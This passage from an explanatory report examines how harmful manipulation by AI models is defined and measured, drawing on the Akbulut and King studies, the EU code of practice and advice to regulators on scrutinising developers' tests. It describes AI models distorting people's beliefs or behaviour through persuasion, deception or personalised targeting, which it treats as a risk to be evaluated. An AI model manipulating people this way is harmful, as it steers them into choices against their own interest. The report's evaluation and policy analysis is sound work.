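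Defining the risk by harm is reasonable because it covers choices with no correct answer, such as votes, and true statements used to frighten someone into a bad decision. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) likewise distinguishes facts that help people choose in their own interest from tactics that trick them into harmful choices.

But experiments cannot ethically cause serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for it. They acknowledge that honest persuasion can cause these changes as well as manipulation, so the effectiveness score has the same weakness as the 12-point example. King also reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another, and that the model was least effective on health. One overall score would therefore be misleading even as a measure of how much beliefs and behaviour changed.

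Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, signatories that provide the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Because it mentions distortion, this description is more closely related to accuracy than Google's definition, but the code does not prescribe a way to measure distortion. The EU's AI Act separately bans some manipulative techniques, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

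Under the code, developers largely choose their own tests, and that choice could determine how risky a model appears. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. Where a question has a known answer, regulators could also ask how far people's beliefs were from it before and after the conversation. Developers who already collect beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 could calculate this with little extra work, provided they include both true and false claims.
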